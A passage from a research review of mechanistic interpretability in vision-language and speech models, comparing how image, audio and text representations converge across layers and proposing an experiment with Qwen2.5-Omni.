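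*Same Task, Different Circuits* (Nikankin, Arad et al., 2025) used a stricter method and found much less sharing. It tested three vision-language models on five tasks, each with an image version and a text version, such as counting the bananas in a picture or in a list of words. For each version, it looked for a circuit, the smallest set of attention heads and neurons that preserves more than 80% of the model's performance. On average, the circuits contained 7% of the model's components for text and 15% for images. After correction for chance, the text and image circuits shared only 18% of their components.

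Circuits with different components can still do the same thing. When Nikankin and colleagues swapped the later parts of the circuits, either those that process the question or those that produce the answer, the circuits still worked. When they swapped the parts that process the image or the list itself, performance fell to the level of random components. The closest result for speech comes from Modica and colleagues, who found that factual recall carries over only partly from written to spoken prompts.

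Nikankin and colleagues also matched each image token to the most similar text token at the same layer. This is nearly the reverse of Xiang's Alignment Path Score, which starts from the text tokens. Similarity rose slowly with depth and became high only after most of the information had moved from the image to later positions. On this measure too, images align with text late, perhaps too late for the alignment to be useful.

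To test this, Nikankin and colleagues copied image states from later layers back into earlier ones, which gave the model more layers in which to process the more text-like versions. Accuracy on images rose by 4.6 points on average, closing about 32% of the gap between images and text. The gain was 17.8 points for judging sentiment in Pixtral but only 0.3 for recalling facts in Qwen2-VL. They searched many combinations of layers and reported the best, which tends to inflate a gain. Copying text states back helped less in about 79% of cases, so neither the search nor the additional processing seems to explain the whole effect. However, text accuracy was already higher and had less room to rise.

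This edit would suit speech well because, unlike Xiang's angle projection, it adds nothing from the transcript. Qwen2-Audio would be a good candidate, since its speech states resemble text most in the last layers.

### What speech shares with text and images do not

Having an exact transcript should help speech representations converge with text. Each spoken word has one written counterpart, and training on transcription rewards the model for finding it. An image can be captioned in many ways. One person might caption a photograph "a dog on a beach" and another "low tide in the evening", and most patches show sand or sky that neither caption describes in detail. Even a perfect model could not give every patch the same representation as a particular word in a caption.

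Speech also has the same word order as text. When a model processes "France" in a recording, the earlier positions contain "The capital of", as in text, so the context and the likely next word are the same. Image patches usually enter row by row, which does not correspond to the order of words in a sentence. Text states contain predictions as well as words, so speech can share more with them than images can. The ordered matches that Xiang and colleagues found between words and speech states have no equivalent for photographs.

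The spread of a spoken word over time should hinder convergence. Its first positions may fit many words, and a model that processes speech from left to right cannot use the later positions until they arrive. An object in an image also covers many patches, but the image encoder processes the whole picture before the language model receives any of them. Whisper's encoder does much the same for speech. The difficulty should therefore be greatest for models that receive discrete units or process speech as it arrives.

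Some developers already treat images and speech differently. *Stream-Omni* (2025) joins image vectors and text into one sequence. For speech, it adds layers below the text model that map speech to text, and layers above it that generate speech. This design uses speech's close correspondence to text, which images lack.

On balance, these differences should make speech converge with text more closely than images do, though not necessarily at an earlier layer. The published measurements cannot confirm this, because the models differ in their encoders and training as well as in their inputs.

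### Images and speech in the same model

Omni models, which accept images, audio and text, remove many of those differences. Several studies from 2026 examine more than one kind of input in these models. *Understanding Cross-Modal Inconsistency through Representation Subspaces in Omni Models* (2026) comes closest to the comparison needed here, because it compares the hidden states of images, audio and text by layer and token.

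*Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best* (2026) examines emotion in text, audio and images in Qwen2.5-Omni, Phi-4-Multimodal and MiniCPM-o, and distinguishes the layers where emotion is easiest to read from those where changing it has the most effect. *Do Audio-Visual Large Language Models Really See and Hear?* (2026) uses the logit lens to look for the meaning of sounds, and blocks attention to trace how sound and vision combine. Neither emotion nor the meaning of a sound requires a transcript, so these studies are closer to Wu's audio test than to tests of whether spoken and written words converge.

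Comparing a photograph and its caption with a recording and its transcript, even within one model, would mix the effect of the input type with the effect of having an exact transcript, which a photograph lacks. Pictures of written words could separate the two effects because they are images with exact transcripts. Krojer and colleagues give an example in which the latent lens recovers exactly the words printed in an image, while the logit lens tends to give a likely continuation, such as "potato" at the word "couch". One of Nikankin's tasks also uses an image of text, a sum written on a white background.

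Researchers could give Qwen2.5-Omni "The capital of France is" as typed text, as a picture of the text and as a recording, then compare all three at every layer. The picture and the recording would contain the same words in the same order. If only the picture converged with the typed text, ordinary images' lack of a transcript could not explain the difference between images and speech. Variation in how people speak or the spread of words over time would be a more likely obstacle to convergence. If both converged but ordinary photographs did not, the exact transcript and shared word order would be the more likely explanation.
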